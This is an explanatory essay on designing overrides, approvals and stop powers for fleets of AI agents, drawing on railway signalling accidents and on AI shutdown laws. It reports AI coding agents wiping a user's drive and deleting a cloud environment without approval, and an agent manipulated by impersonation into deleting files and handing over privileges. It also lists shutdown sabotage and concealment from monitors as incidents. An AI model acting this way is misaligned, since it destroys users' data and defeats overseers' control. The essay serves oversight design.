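If only 1% of refusals are genuine, 69 overrides have an even chance of including at least one genuine refusal. A busy fleet could produce 69 refusals in a morning. Genuine refusals may also come in clusters, for example during fog or after a botched software update, so a long run of false alarms is weak evidence about the next refusal.

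Checking changes the odds, but how much depends on the evidence. Take the blocked disk wipe in the server example, where the engineer was fairly sure that the backup had finished. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the refusal is genuine) / P(evidence if it is false)

If the refusal initially has a 5% chance of being genuine, the odds are 1 to 19. Suppose the engineer would feel this sure in 90% of cases where the backup exists and in 30% of cases where it doesn't. Her confidence then cuts the odds by a factor of only three, to 1 to 57, which leaves a 1.7% chance that the backup is missing.

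Suppose she instead tries to restore some files from the backup. If this test succeeds in 99% of cases where the backup is sound and 1% of cases where it isn't, a success cuts the chance that the backup is unsound to about 0.05% (odds of 1 to 1,881). Unlike her confidence, a successful test meets the 99.9% certainty that the earlier example required for a release.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for how often signallers' overrides are wrong. Accident reports can show how overrides go wrong, but they can't give a rate, because investigators study the overrides that end badly while thousands of correct ones leave little trace.

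### Approving what agents do

Many AI agents ask a person for approval before they take certain actions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of these requests. Its usage data from the same year show that new users turned the requests off and let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. This rose to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

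A perfectly careful user would approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure how careful users are, a company would have to mix in test requests that should be refused but do no harm if approved, and count how many are approved. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the agent and stepped in when needed, which could be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo.

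In late 2025, Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped a user's entire drive after he asked it to clear a cache. The Register reported that he had been using a mode in which the agent runs commands without asking. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a cloud service, and that the agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment. The resulting outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

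The problem in both cases was that the agent could act without approval, either because someone had switched off the approval step or because the agent's permissions had made it unnecessary. Cases where someone clicked "approve" out of habit are harder to find, because the log looks the same whether or not the person read the request.

A refusal also differs from a routine request. A coding agent may ask permission to edit a file only because its settings require it to ask before any edit. A permission gate blocks an action because there is a conflict or a missing condition. If both appear as the same box with the same "approve" button, the engineer will get used to approving hundreds of routine requests and dismiss the rare refusal in the same way. The company should present refusals differently, and approving a routine request should never be able to override one.

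### Giving the reason for a refusal

The interlocking at Bad Aibling did not directly show why it was keeping the signal red, so the signaller had to work out the reason from the panel. In software, the gate can instead report which of its four conditions a request failed.

| Message | What the engineer should do first |
|---|---|
| Agent 17 has a lease on this database until 02:05 | Wait, or find out what agent 17 is doing |
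| The request names layout 41, but the layout is now 42 | Have the agent read the new layout and plan again |
| The last backup failed | Run another backup |
| The gate can't reach the backup records | Test the backup directly, then repair the connection |

Only the last message suggests a fault in the gate or its connections. A railway signal shows red both when there is a train ahead and when the equipment can't detect whether there is one, but a gate can report these cases with different messages and still block the action in both. The engineer would then have no reason to treat the first three messages as faults, unless she has separate evidence that the gate's records are wrong.

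The engineer also has to decide how far to trust the agent that made the request. An agent may argue persuasively that the gate is mistaken, but its argument is weak evidence if it relies on the same outdated information that led to the refusal. She should ask for proof when an agent says there is no conflict, but be quick to believe one that reports a conflict. The driver at Dieburg was telling the signaller that his train was still in the section, and believing him would have caused a short delay at most.

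For refusals with serious consequences, the screen could prompt her to name the cause she has ruled out and the evidence she used. A colleague can check an answer such as "The backup exists because I restored three files from it." The reasoning that led Honey to use his key was more like "The record is probably out of date."

Some warnings are only alerts and don't block the action, but the same presumption should apply to them. Under it, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had to find a harmless explanation for the alert of 27 June 2026 before advising that the test need not stop.

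### When refusals do harm

Refusals can cause harm. A false red signal delays hundreds of passengers, and an agent that can't install a security update leaves a server exposed. If the gate blocks too much, people will also find ways around it. An engineer who faces 470 wrong refusals a day, the figure calculated earlier, may turn the gate off, which is worse than an occasional bad override.

German railways have had a similar argument. Pachl reports complaints that the precautions for equipment faults are excessive and slow trains down. He replies that these precautions are meant for rare situations, so if they noticeably affect punctuality, the real problem is that faults happen too often.

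This is the better answer for agents too. When 5% of refusals are genuine, there are 19 false ones for each genuine one. If the company eliminates 90% of the false refusals, about two will remain for each genuine one. The engineer will then have about seven times as long to examine each refusal, and 34% of them will be genuine, so it would be hard to form a habit of dismissing them.

The company can reduce some false alarms without weakening its rules. For example, when Tether blocked a search because it would open secret files, telling agents to exclude those files from their searches would have prevented the false alarm. Sandboxes can also help, since an agent needs fewer permissions if its mistakes can't spread. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission requests in its own use of Claude Code by 84%.

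Simply making the gate more lenient is riskier, because it may also let through actions the gate was right to block. A company that relaxes a rule to get rid of false alarms should therefore test the new rule on actions the gate rightly blocked in the past and confirm that they are still blocked.

The company should treat every false refusal as a defect to repair until it has fixed the cause, even if the override took only a second. The South Eastern Railway's signallers could keep trains moving past a faulty treadle by turning the key, which made the faults easy to tolerate.

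## Limiting an override in scope and time

Some overrides will be wrong no matter how carefully an overseer checks them, so it matters how much protection each one removes and for how long. The Sykes key released the lock but did nothing to slow the next train. The European Train Control System (ETCS) has an Override function with much tighter limits.

### The Override function

If an ETCS train passes the end of its movement authority, the on-board computer applies the emergency brakes until the train stops. Sometimes a train has to pass that point, for example because a radio failure has kept a new authority from arriving. The Override function suspends this emergency braking only to let the train pass that point.

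Only the signaller can authorise an override. Under the European Union Agency for Railways' operating rules (ERA, 2019), the signaller first checks that the route meets all its conditions, then gives the driver a numbered instruction that includes any speed restrictions.

The driver checks the speed limit and presses two buttons, one for overrides and one for the end of authority. According to ERA's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)*, the second button works only if the train is at or below a set speed and the computer is in a suitable mode and has valid train data. A symbol stays on the screen while the override is active, and the driver must keep below a ceiling speed. The instructions are in ERA's *Generic ETCS Driver's Handbook*, which the agency updated in 2025.

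The override ends automatically when any one of seven conditions listed in the handbook is met. For example, it ends when the train passes the old end of authority, when a stop order or a new authority arrives, or after a set time or distance. If it ends before the train passes the old end of authority, the driver has to activate it again.

Each country sets its own limits. DB Netz (2022), the German network operator, gives the values for its radio-controlled lines, and Wåhlander (2015), in *Signal*, gives Sweden's:

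| Limit | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed at which the driver can activate the override | 40 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Highest speed while it is active | 40 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Distance after which it ends | 400 m | 100 m |
| Time after which it ends | 255 seconds | 60 seconds |

A train at 40 km/h covers 400 metres in 36 seconds and 100 metres in nine, so it will usually reach the distance limit before the time limit expires. The time limit matters mainly if the driver activates the override and then doesn't move the train.

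The low speed makes a wrong override much less dangerous. The trains at Bad Aibling needed about 300 metres to stop from 100 km/h. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same braking they would have needed about 48 metres from 40 km/h.

### What stays switched on

Once past the end of authority, the train normally runs in a mode called Staff Responsible. The driver is responsible for the movement, but according to ERA's *Staff responsible (SR)*, the computer still enforces a ceiling speed and a maximum distance, and stops the train from running backwards. Trackside equipment can still order the train to stop.

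The driver must also check the track and the points, and go slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle in view. The signaller can waive the low speed requirement only after establishing that the line is clear. Full supervision returns when the trackside equipment sends the command, so the driver doesn't have to remember to switch it back on.

These limits have gaps. Germany sets no maximum distance for this mode, and Sweden allows up to 10 km. The driver of a stationary train can also enter different speed and distance limits. The computer doesn't check whether the signaller has given permission before it allows an override, so compliance with that rule depends on the driver. A permission gate can do better by rejecting any override that lacks a valid approval.

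### Isolating the equipment

ETCS also has a much cruder mode, described in ERA's *Isolation (IS)*, that physically disconnects the equipment from the brakes or from other systems on the train. The driver can always activate it. Railways need such a mode because a faulty computer that held the brakes on could otherwise block a line for hours.

Isolation removes every intervention by the system, with no timer or distance limit, until someone puts the equipment back into service. This takes a special procedure, which has to prove that the equipment is safe to use. An override suspends only one reaction, for a few hundred metres at most.

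### Wootton Bassett

On 7 March 2015, the crew of a steam train in Wiltshire isolated their protection equipment to cancel a single brake application. RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) describes the locomotive's two protection systems. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn before a caution signal or speed restriction and brakes the train if the driver doesn't respond in time. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast.

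The driver had his head out of the cab window because condensation and exhaust were blocking his view. When the horn sounded for a speed restriction, he took 4.1 seconds to respond. The limit was 2.7 seconds, so the brakes came on. The rules required him to stop and call the signaller, but he knew that a steam train takes a while to get moving again and that stopping would probably delay other trains. He signalled to the fireman, who released the brakes by opening a valve near the cab floor.

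The valve stopped both systems from braking the train. Neither man fully understood this, and the cab displays still appeared normal. While the driver was dealing with the brakes, he missed a yellow signal, so he didn't know that the next one was red. TPWS detected the train passing a sensor with a 45 mph limit at 53 mph and sent a brake command, which had no effect.

The driver saw the red signal too late and stopped about 550 metres beyond it, across a junction. (ORR (2016), the British rail regulator's summary of its prosecution, gives the distance as almost 700 metres.) Nobody was hurt, but a passenger train had gone through the junction 44 seconds before he passed the signal.

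The brake application that the crew wanted to cancel lasted 59 seconds, and the train reached the TPWS sensors a few seconds after it ended. The valve bypassed both AWS and TPWS and had no time limit. TPWS would have been working when the train reached the sensors if the valve had bypassed only AWS, or if the bypass had ended with the brake application.

RAIB calculated that TPWS would not have prevented the overrun, but would have stopped the train about 420 metres past the signal, clear of the line that the passenger train had used.

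Opening the valve had almost certainly become accepted practice among some crews. Recorder data survived for only three earlier days of main-line running, and crews had bypassed the brakes on two of them. The valve was supposed to have a seal to show if someone had opened it, but most of the crew members the investigators asked had never seen one on it. ORR found that the company lacked suitable procedures, training and monitoring to prevent such misuse. In October 2015, another of the company's firemen bypassed a TPWS brake application near Doncaster to save time.

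### Six limits for an agent's override

The ETCS function suggests six limits, though some need changing for software:

| Limit | ETCS | Fleet of agents |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Passing an end of authority | The exact command that the gate refused |
| One resource | One train at one place | One named server or database |
| One use | Ends once the train has passed the point | The gate accepts the override once |
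| Short expiry | 60 to 255 seconds | A minute or two in which to start |
| Reduced limit | 40 km/h | Small batches, or a copy ready to restore |
| Automatic return | The trackside equipment restores full supervision | The gate applies every rule to the next request |

Time alone is a weak limit for an agent. In the server fleet, a 60-second override without a limit on uses could allow one agent to take 30 actions. ETCS limits an override by distance as well as time, and the nearest equivalent to distance for an agent is the number of actions.

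The gate itself must count how many times an override is used, because two copies of an agent could present the same override at once. As with locks, it must check the override and mark it as used in one indivisible step, before it sends the command.

The reduced limit depends on the task. An agent that has to delete a million rows can delete 1,000 at a time and stop if the count looks wrong. An agent can't restart a server in small steps, so the limit has to reduce the damage another way, such as keeping a second server ready.

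An override should also replace only the condition that failed. If a lock is the problem, the gate's grant rule becomes:

grant(q) = permitted(q) ∧ no_conflict(q) ∧ (locked(q) ∨ override(q)) ∧ proved(q)

The old wire at Clapham Junction added the same kind of "or" to a signal's circuit. That one stayed until someone found it, whereas this one becomes false as soon as the agent uses the override or the time runs out. A blanket bypass instead puts the "or" around the whole rule:

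grant(q) = (permitted(q) ∧ no_conflict(q) ∧ locked(q) ∧ proved(q)) ∨ bypass

While the bypass is on, the gate grants every request.

### Temporary privileges and agent credentials

Cloud companies already offer permissions that expire. On Amazon's cloud service, a program can take on a role using credentials that last from 15 minutes to 12 hours. Whoever requests the credentials can attach a policy that narrows what they allow but can't widen it. Such a policy is a good way to limit an override's scope, but even the shortest session is long enough for one agent to take 450 actions, so the gate would have to limit the override to a single use.

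Many companies also keep emergency access accounts, often called break-glass accounts, in case nobody can sign in normally. Microsoft advises its cloud customers to have at least two, with permanent administrator rights. They are closer to isolation than to an override because their rights are broad and don't expire. A company probably needs them, but no agent should be able to access one.

Agents often use the credentials of the person they are helping. The company then can't cut off the agent without cutting off the person, and it may not be able to tell from its logs which of them acted. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third records what the user has allowed that agent to do. The proposal extends OAuth, a standard that lets people give one program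 limited access to another without sharing a password.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, also builds on OAuth. Its June 2025 version requires a tool's server to reject access tokens meant for other services, and recommends short-lived tokens. A token limited to one service may still let an agent do a great deal there.

Revocation is harder to enforce than expiry. A server can often verify a signed token without contacting the issuer, which is fast, but it may keep accepting the token after the issuer has cancelled it. The OAuth standard on revocation, from 2013, suggests short-lived tokens as one remedy. An agent in the server fleet could take up to 1,800 actions after the engineer thought she had withdrawn its access if its token lasts an hour, but at most 150 if the token lasts five minutes.

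The problem grows when agents delegate. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, argued in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that existing standards handle simple cases within one company but leave gaps when agents work across companies or pass work to other agents. If an agent has delegated work, cancelling its access must also cancel the access it passed to every agent further down the chain. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still asking for comments on basic questions, including how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

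Inside one company, the gate can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the list of active overrides itself and looking up each one when an agent tries to use it. The engineer revokes an override by deleting it from the list. If the gate can't read the list, it refuses the request. Each override should also be tied to one agent's key so that other agents can't use it.

### A stale lock

Suppose agent 31 is rebuilding an index on server C when the database hangs at 03:10. The agent's program crashes a minute later and its lease soon expires. The lock stays on, because a hung database can't confirm that nothing is still running.

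Agent 64 asks to restart the server, which would clear the fault. The gate blocks the request because of the lock. The gate's other three conditions are met: agent 64 may restart servers, no current lease conflicts with the request, and a standby server has an up-to-date copy of the data and is ready to take over.

The engineer starts by presuming that the lock is protecting something. She finds that agent 31's program ended at 03:11 and that nothing has written to the server's disk in the ten minutes since. The work has stopped, so the lock is stale. At 03:21 she issues an override:

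| | Narrow override | Blanket bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent 64 | All 200 agents |
| Action | One restart | Anything an agent requests |
| Resource | Server C | Every server |
| Check set aside | The lock left by lease 8841 | All of them |
| Checks still in force | Permission, conflicts and the state of the standby | None |
| Expiry | The restart must begin by 03:22:30 | When someone turns the gate back on |
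| Reduced limit | The standby takes over first, and server C comes back read-only | None |
| Afterwards | The gate clears the old lock, then checks the database before allowing changes | The old lock is still there |

Naming the lease in the override protects against a change in the last few seconds. The database might recover at 03:21:20 and confirm that agent 31's work has ended, and the gate could then give agent 90 a new lease on the database. The lock would now belong to agent 90's lease, so the override would no longer match and the gate would refuse the restart. A blanket bypass would let agent 64 restart the server in the middle of agent 90's work.

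The remaining checks matter too. If the standby failed at 03:21:40, the fourth condition would become false, and the gate would block agent 64 from taking down the only other server with the data.

The 90 seconds apply only to starting the restart, which then continues under an ordinary lease. If the restart fails, the engineer has to issue a new override before agent 64 can try again, and the failure gives her a reason to look more closely first.

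A blanket bypass lasting ten minutes would let 60,000 actions through unchecked. If the gate should have refused one in 10,000 of them, about six actions would go ahead that shouldn't have. The bypass also wouldn't remove the stale lock, so once the engineer turned the gate back on, it would refuse the next request for server C.

### When there is no time

An engineer with a failing system shouldn't have to fill in eight fields while customers are waiting. The refusal already identifies the agent, the action, the server and the condition that failed, so the gate can draft the override for her to confirm. Most of her time goes on checking that the lock is stale, so a blanket bypass is quicker only if she skips that check.

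Many emergencies call for a stop, which the operator can make as broad as necessary. People also tend to treat delays as emergencies. The crew at Wootton Bassett, for example, were in no danger when the brakes came on, and the rules already covered what to do.

The objection is stronger when one fault causes many refusals. Suppose a network failure leaves stale locks on 40 servers. If each override took two minutes, the engineer would need 80 minutes to issue them all. She could instead issue one override that lists the 40 servers and allows one restart on each, in groups of five. A script could check every server for unfinished work beforehand, and each group would start only if the previous one had come back properly. At three minutes a group, the restarts would take 24 minutes. ERA similarly lets European countries allow one instruction to cover several consecutive stop markers on railways.

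If the gate is broken, a narrow override won't work, because nothing can enforce its limits. The engineer then needs something closer to isolation. She should stop the agents, then do the urgent work herself through the recovery account. Before the agents return, someone should test the gate with forbidden requests, as after a rule change. Restarting 40 servers by hand will be slow, but a mistake will affect one server at a time.

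## Who may stop and who may release

A permission gate can enforce the limits of an override, but a company still has to decide who may issue one. Railways let almost anyone stop a train, but very few people can authorise a train to proceed when the signalling would otherwise hold it.

### The railway's tiers

Details vary by country and period, but the division usually looks something like this:

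| | May stop | May release past a refusal | May restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The train, if it is at a platform; elsewhere the alarm alerts the driver | Nothing | Nothing |
| Driver | Their own train, and others nearby by emergency call | Nothing alone | Their own train, if the signals allow |
| Signaller | Any train approaching their signals | One train past one red signal, after checks | Traffic on their stretch of line |
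| Controller | Services across a whole line | Usually nothing | Services, in an order the controller chooses |
| Maintenance technician | Faulty equipment, which may close the line it protects | Nothing, though they may open and reset locked apparatus | The equipment, after testing it |
| Regulator | A type of train or a practice, on every railway it oversees | Nothing | Only what it stopped |

A release normally takes two people, the signaller who authorises it and the driver who carries it out. Either can refuse, but the driver often has no way to tell that the signaller is wrong. At Bad Aibling, the eastbound driver couldn't see the green signal for the train that was about to come towards him.

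Passengers have the least authority because they know the least about other trains. As Perez recounts, an 1868 British law gave them a way to contact the crew, and the modern rule still requires only a way to reach someone who can take appropriate action. Railways also discourage misuse with fines. In 1933 the notice on the alarm handle listed a £5 penalty.

A regulator can act without knowing about any particular train. After the Lac-Mégantic disaster, Transport Canada ordered that no locomotive attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods be left unattended on a main track. The order changed what every crew had to do at the end of a shift.

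The technician has a separate row partly because of accidents like Battersea Park, where a signaller opened the apparatus himself. A signaller with trains waiting has a strong incentive to believe that the equipment is broken, so someone else should make that judgement.

### California's refinery rule

Letting anyone stop a machine works well if stopping is safe. In an oil refinery or a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can be dangerous, so the person who presses the button needs to know the right shutdown sequence.

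California changed its rules after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Since 2017, refineries there have had to let any employee recommend shutting down all or part of a process that looks dangerous. The decision to shut it down can be made by the qualified operator who runs that unit. Under US federal law, a worker may only refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, which protects the worker but leaves the plant running.

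The California rule fails if the operator ignores a recommendation or misreads the danger. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure in the equipment. The staff attributed this to a familiar problem with condensate, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and four workers died. The staff's training didn't prevent the mistake, which their experience of the plant probably encouraged.

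A fleet can use both arrangements. Making the gate refuse new leases is fairly safe, so many people should be able to do it. Ending an agent's program halfway through a database migration is riskier, like shutting down a refinery. Anyone at the server company should be able to recommend it, but someone who understands the migration should give the order. If that person doesn't answer within two minutes, the gate could stop granting new leases until they answer.

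*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar split for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Either technical staff or the leadership could trigger an emergency pause, but a board of technical experts would have to approve training a new model or expanding a system's permissions. Staff could also raise safety concerns through a dissent channel, anonymously through a surrogate if they wished, and each concern would have to be resolved as well as recorded.

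A warning also has to arrive quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

### The same tiers in a fleet

The server company could divide the powers over its 200 agents as follows. The safety lead is a named person who is responsible for the fleet's safety and has no targets for how much work the fleet completes.

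| | May stop | May release past a refusal | May restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | Itself, and new work on one resource for two minutes | Nothing | Nothing |
| The coordinator | Any agent, or all of them | Nothing, but it may draft a request | Nothing |
| The overseer on duty | Any part of the fleet | One action, if a mistake would be easy to undo | Agents that she stopped herself, after a minor fault |
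| A second approver | Any part of the fleet | One irreversible action, jointly with another approver | Nothing alone |
| The safety lead | Any part of the fleet, or a type of action | One irreversible action, jointly with another approver | The whole fleet, once someone else has checked the fix |
| The model's developer | The model, for every customer | Nothing | Access to the model, but not the fleet |
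| A public authority | Whatever the law allows | Nothing | Only what it stopped |

An agent's alarm, like a passenger's, should have a local effect. Suppose a fleet takes 100 actions a second and raises one false alarm in every 10,000 actions, or one for every 100 seconds of work. If each alarm stopped the whole fleet for two minutes, it would be stopped more than half the time. If each alarm only paused new work on one database, most agents would carry on.

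The developer can stop the model but can't see what the agents are doing with it. Withdrawing the model may leave agent 88's migration half finished, so the company needs a way to complete or reverse such jobs without the model.

Companies also need to assign these powers before an emergency. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies have "no prayer" of making a kill switch system work. Mark Nitzberg pointed out that people may have to decide whether to use a kill switch before they have all the information. An engineer can make that decision more easily if she already knows she has the authority.

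### How much power the coordinator should have

The main reason to let a coordinating agent stop the fleet is speed. In the 90-second stop described earlier, the agents took 7,000 actions during the 70 seconds spent on detection and decision. A coordinator that watches all 200 agents could prevent most of those actions. If it stopped the fleet needlessly for ten minutes every week, the company would lose about 0.1% of the fleet's working time.

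The main worry is that someone could trick the coordinator. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges after a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told it to do so. A coordinator could be fooled in the same way, so its stop command should be able to halt agents but not delete anything or give anyone new access. A person's command to the coordinator should need a cryptographic key, since anyone can copy a name.

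A faulty coordinator might also stop an agent checking its work. The company can prevent this by putting the monitors and the gate outside the coordinator's control. Even then, the coordinator may fail to detect a problem it helped cause, so the overseer still needs her own stop button and view of the fleet.

Letting the coordinator release actions would save the overseer a lot of time. It probably has more information than she does about why an agent is trying to restart a server, and it can look up the evidence in seconds. But the coordinator's job is to get work done, and it may rely on the same outdated record as the agent. If it runs on the same model as the agents, it may also make the same mistakes. An attacker who took control of a coordinator with this power could get past the gate.

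A better way to get most of the speed is to have the gate clear stale locks itself, so that the coordinator needs no power to override the gate. If a program can establish that a lock is stale, for example because the agent's process has ended and nothing has written to the disk for ten minutes, engineers can add that test to the gate's rules. For cases that need judgement, the coordinator can collect the evidence and draft the override, and a person can decide.

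The coordinator shouldn't approve a restart either, for the reasons given earlier. Once a person has approved one, the coordinator can usefully decide which agents restart first, much as a railway controller decides which services resume first.

### Approval by two people out of three

Suppose the overseer, the second approver and the safety lead can each approve the release of an irreversible action. Each wrongly approves 5% of the requests that they ought to refuse, and each is available 95% of the time. If their mistakes and absences are independent, the results depend on how many of them have to agree:

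| Rule | Wrong releases | Time when enough people are available |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 5% | 95% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 99.99% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| All three | 0.01% | 85.7% |

Under the second rule, a wrong release happens unless all three people refuse, so its probability is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. This is the risk if an agent can keep asking until someone says yes. Under the two-of-three rule, exactly two people or all three have to be wrong:

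3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The chance that at least two people are available has the same form:

3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ = 0.99275

Requiring any two of three people is therefore safer than relying on one person, and enough people will be available more often. Requiring all three is safer still, but someone will be missing about one time in seven.

For stops, it is safer to let any one person act. If each of the three has an 80% chance of recognising a real danger, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%. The chance that at least two do is only 89.6%, so if two people had to agree, they would fail to stop the fleet in about one danger in ten. Letting anyone stop the fleet also leads to more needless stops, but those usually cause only delay.

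Two-person approval also takes up a second person's time, so the company should save it for actions that are hard to undo, such as wiping a disk. Fewer than two approvers will be available for about 64 hours a year, many of them at night or on holidays. These actions should stay blocked during those hours. If the work can't wait, a person can do it through the recovery account while the agents are stopped.

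### Why three approvers may count as one

The figure of 0.7% depends on the three people making different mistakes. They won't if they all look at the same screen. Suppose that for 2% of the requests they ought to refuse, a faulty display shows a good backup that doesn't exist, and everyone approves. For the remaining 98%, each person wrongly approves about 3.1%, so that each person's overall error rate is still 5%. Then the two-of-three rule gives

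0.02 + 0.98 × (3 × 0.031² × 0.969 + 0.031³) ≈ 0.023

That is 2.3%, about three times the earlier figure. Requiring all three people to agree would reduce it only to about 2%, and adding a hundred more people wouldn't lower it further, so the company would do better to fix the display.

Deference has a similar effect. Suppose two people must both approve a release, and each alone would wrongly approve 5% of bad requests. If they decide independently, both will approve 0.25% of bad requests. If the second person sees the first's approval and therefore approves half of the bad requests the first let through, the figure rises to 2.5%.

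People also defer to machines. Perez cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong, and on the opposite tendency to overrule a machine that is right. He also cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people can't perform the oversight these policies require, but that the policies make the algorithms seem legitimate anyway. If the coordinator drafts an override and recommends approval, its recommendation could mislead all three approvers at once.

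Both problems occurred in the railway accidents described earlier. At St Johns, the register lad deferred to the signaller, and at Nidderau, the second person relied on a faulty display.

At the server company, the two approvers should therefore use different evidence. For the blocked disk wipe, the overseer could test the backup by restoring some files, while the second approver checks with the storage system that the backup is complete. Each should decide before seeing the other's answer or the coordinator's recommendation. If the company uses AI models as extra approvers, several copies of one model should count as one approver at most.

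### Perez's four questions

So far the company has made its own rules, but some stops have to come from outside it. Perez proposes four questions that any system for stopping a dangerous technology has to answer: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts.

The rule for an escalator is simple: anyone present may press the stop button, since the danger is visible and no expertise is needed. On a railway, passengers as well as staff may have useful knowledge of a danger, but a passenger's warning has to reach someone who can act on it.

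With AI agents, the evidence of a problem and the power to stop it often belong to different people. Suppose a customer of the server company notices that her backups have disappeared. She has the best evidence but can't stop the agents, and the engineer who has that authority may not know about the missing files. The cloud provider can switch off the machines without knowing what the agents are doing. A report from the customer should at least be able to trigger a check, and the company could let its support staff pause deletions while someone investigates.

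Perez used the four questions to examine 40 legal and company instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and AI companies' safety frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. They come from the EU, China, South Korea, Vietnam and California. Only three, one each from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system while it is running.

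The other four are mostly about ending a service or a use. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, if a customer modifies a licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the customer must stop using the system. That rule doesn't cover an agent that deletes backups, however much damage it does.

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit the companies to delaying or halting development or deployment in some circumstances, but none provides for halting a model that is already running. The companies might still do so, since companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the incidents Perez studied. But outsiders can't hold them to it, because they haven't promised it.

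The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. It therefore understates governments' powers over some physical fleets. Texas, for example, can suspend or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle isn't in a safe condition.

### The EU, Korea and Vietnam

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with stopping mainly in Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that a human overseer can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk.

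Both duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the Act doesn't define a safe state. No public authority may press the stop button. Authorities can require a company to withdraw or recall a system, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. The deployer largely judges for itself whether there is a risk, often relying on the provider's instructions. It can suspend only its own use, so the same system may keep running elsewhere.

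The European Commission can separately require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This could remove a dangerous model from the market, but it is a poor way to halt a fleet that takes 8.6 million actions a day.

South Korea gives officials a more direct power. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This is one of the few laws in the survey that let an official act before harm occurs.

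However, the government may only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function, so a company could receive a request it cannot carry out. The law also names no lead agency, and Perez doubts that such a scattered power could deal with a real emergency. The law wouldn't cover the deleted backups unless losing them put someone's life or health at risk.

Perez considers Vietnam's division of responsibilities the most complete in any national law he examined. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also order a suspension or recall. But the law doesn't specify who coordinates a stop across several companies.

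Such coordination can be difficult without legal powers. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, internet companies and antivirus firms formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant later said the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because they would quit.

Perez proposes a public emergency power over the infrastructure that agents run on, including computing providers and the gateways to the agents' tools. Each order would give reasons, name the activity to be stopped and set conditions for resuming it. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was needed.

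The stop should outlast the order, in keeping with the earlier rule that a stop should not end by itself. When the order expires, the government can no longer force the company to keep its agents off, but the gate should keep refusing leases until the company's own safety lead approves a restart.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law for stopping a running AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would create one. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

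The company would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. If a "covered incident" occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The definition includes:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction
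- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance itself. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. A request the department didn't answer within five days would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

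This means the stop takes effect before any argument about it, which makes sense if delay is dangerous. It also gives the department more power than some other American safety officials have. For instance, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the site, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it.

But the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident had occurred. Sabotage of a shutdown would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, but a dangerous fault would not count until it had caused one of the listed events. The bill asks the department to consider requiring companies to have graduated measures, such as slowing a system down or switching to an earlier version, ready for a credible risk. It doesn't let the department order companies to use those measures before an incident. Perez points out that the bill also sets no time limit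 on an order and no conditions for lifting it.

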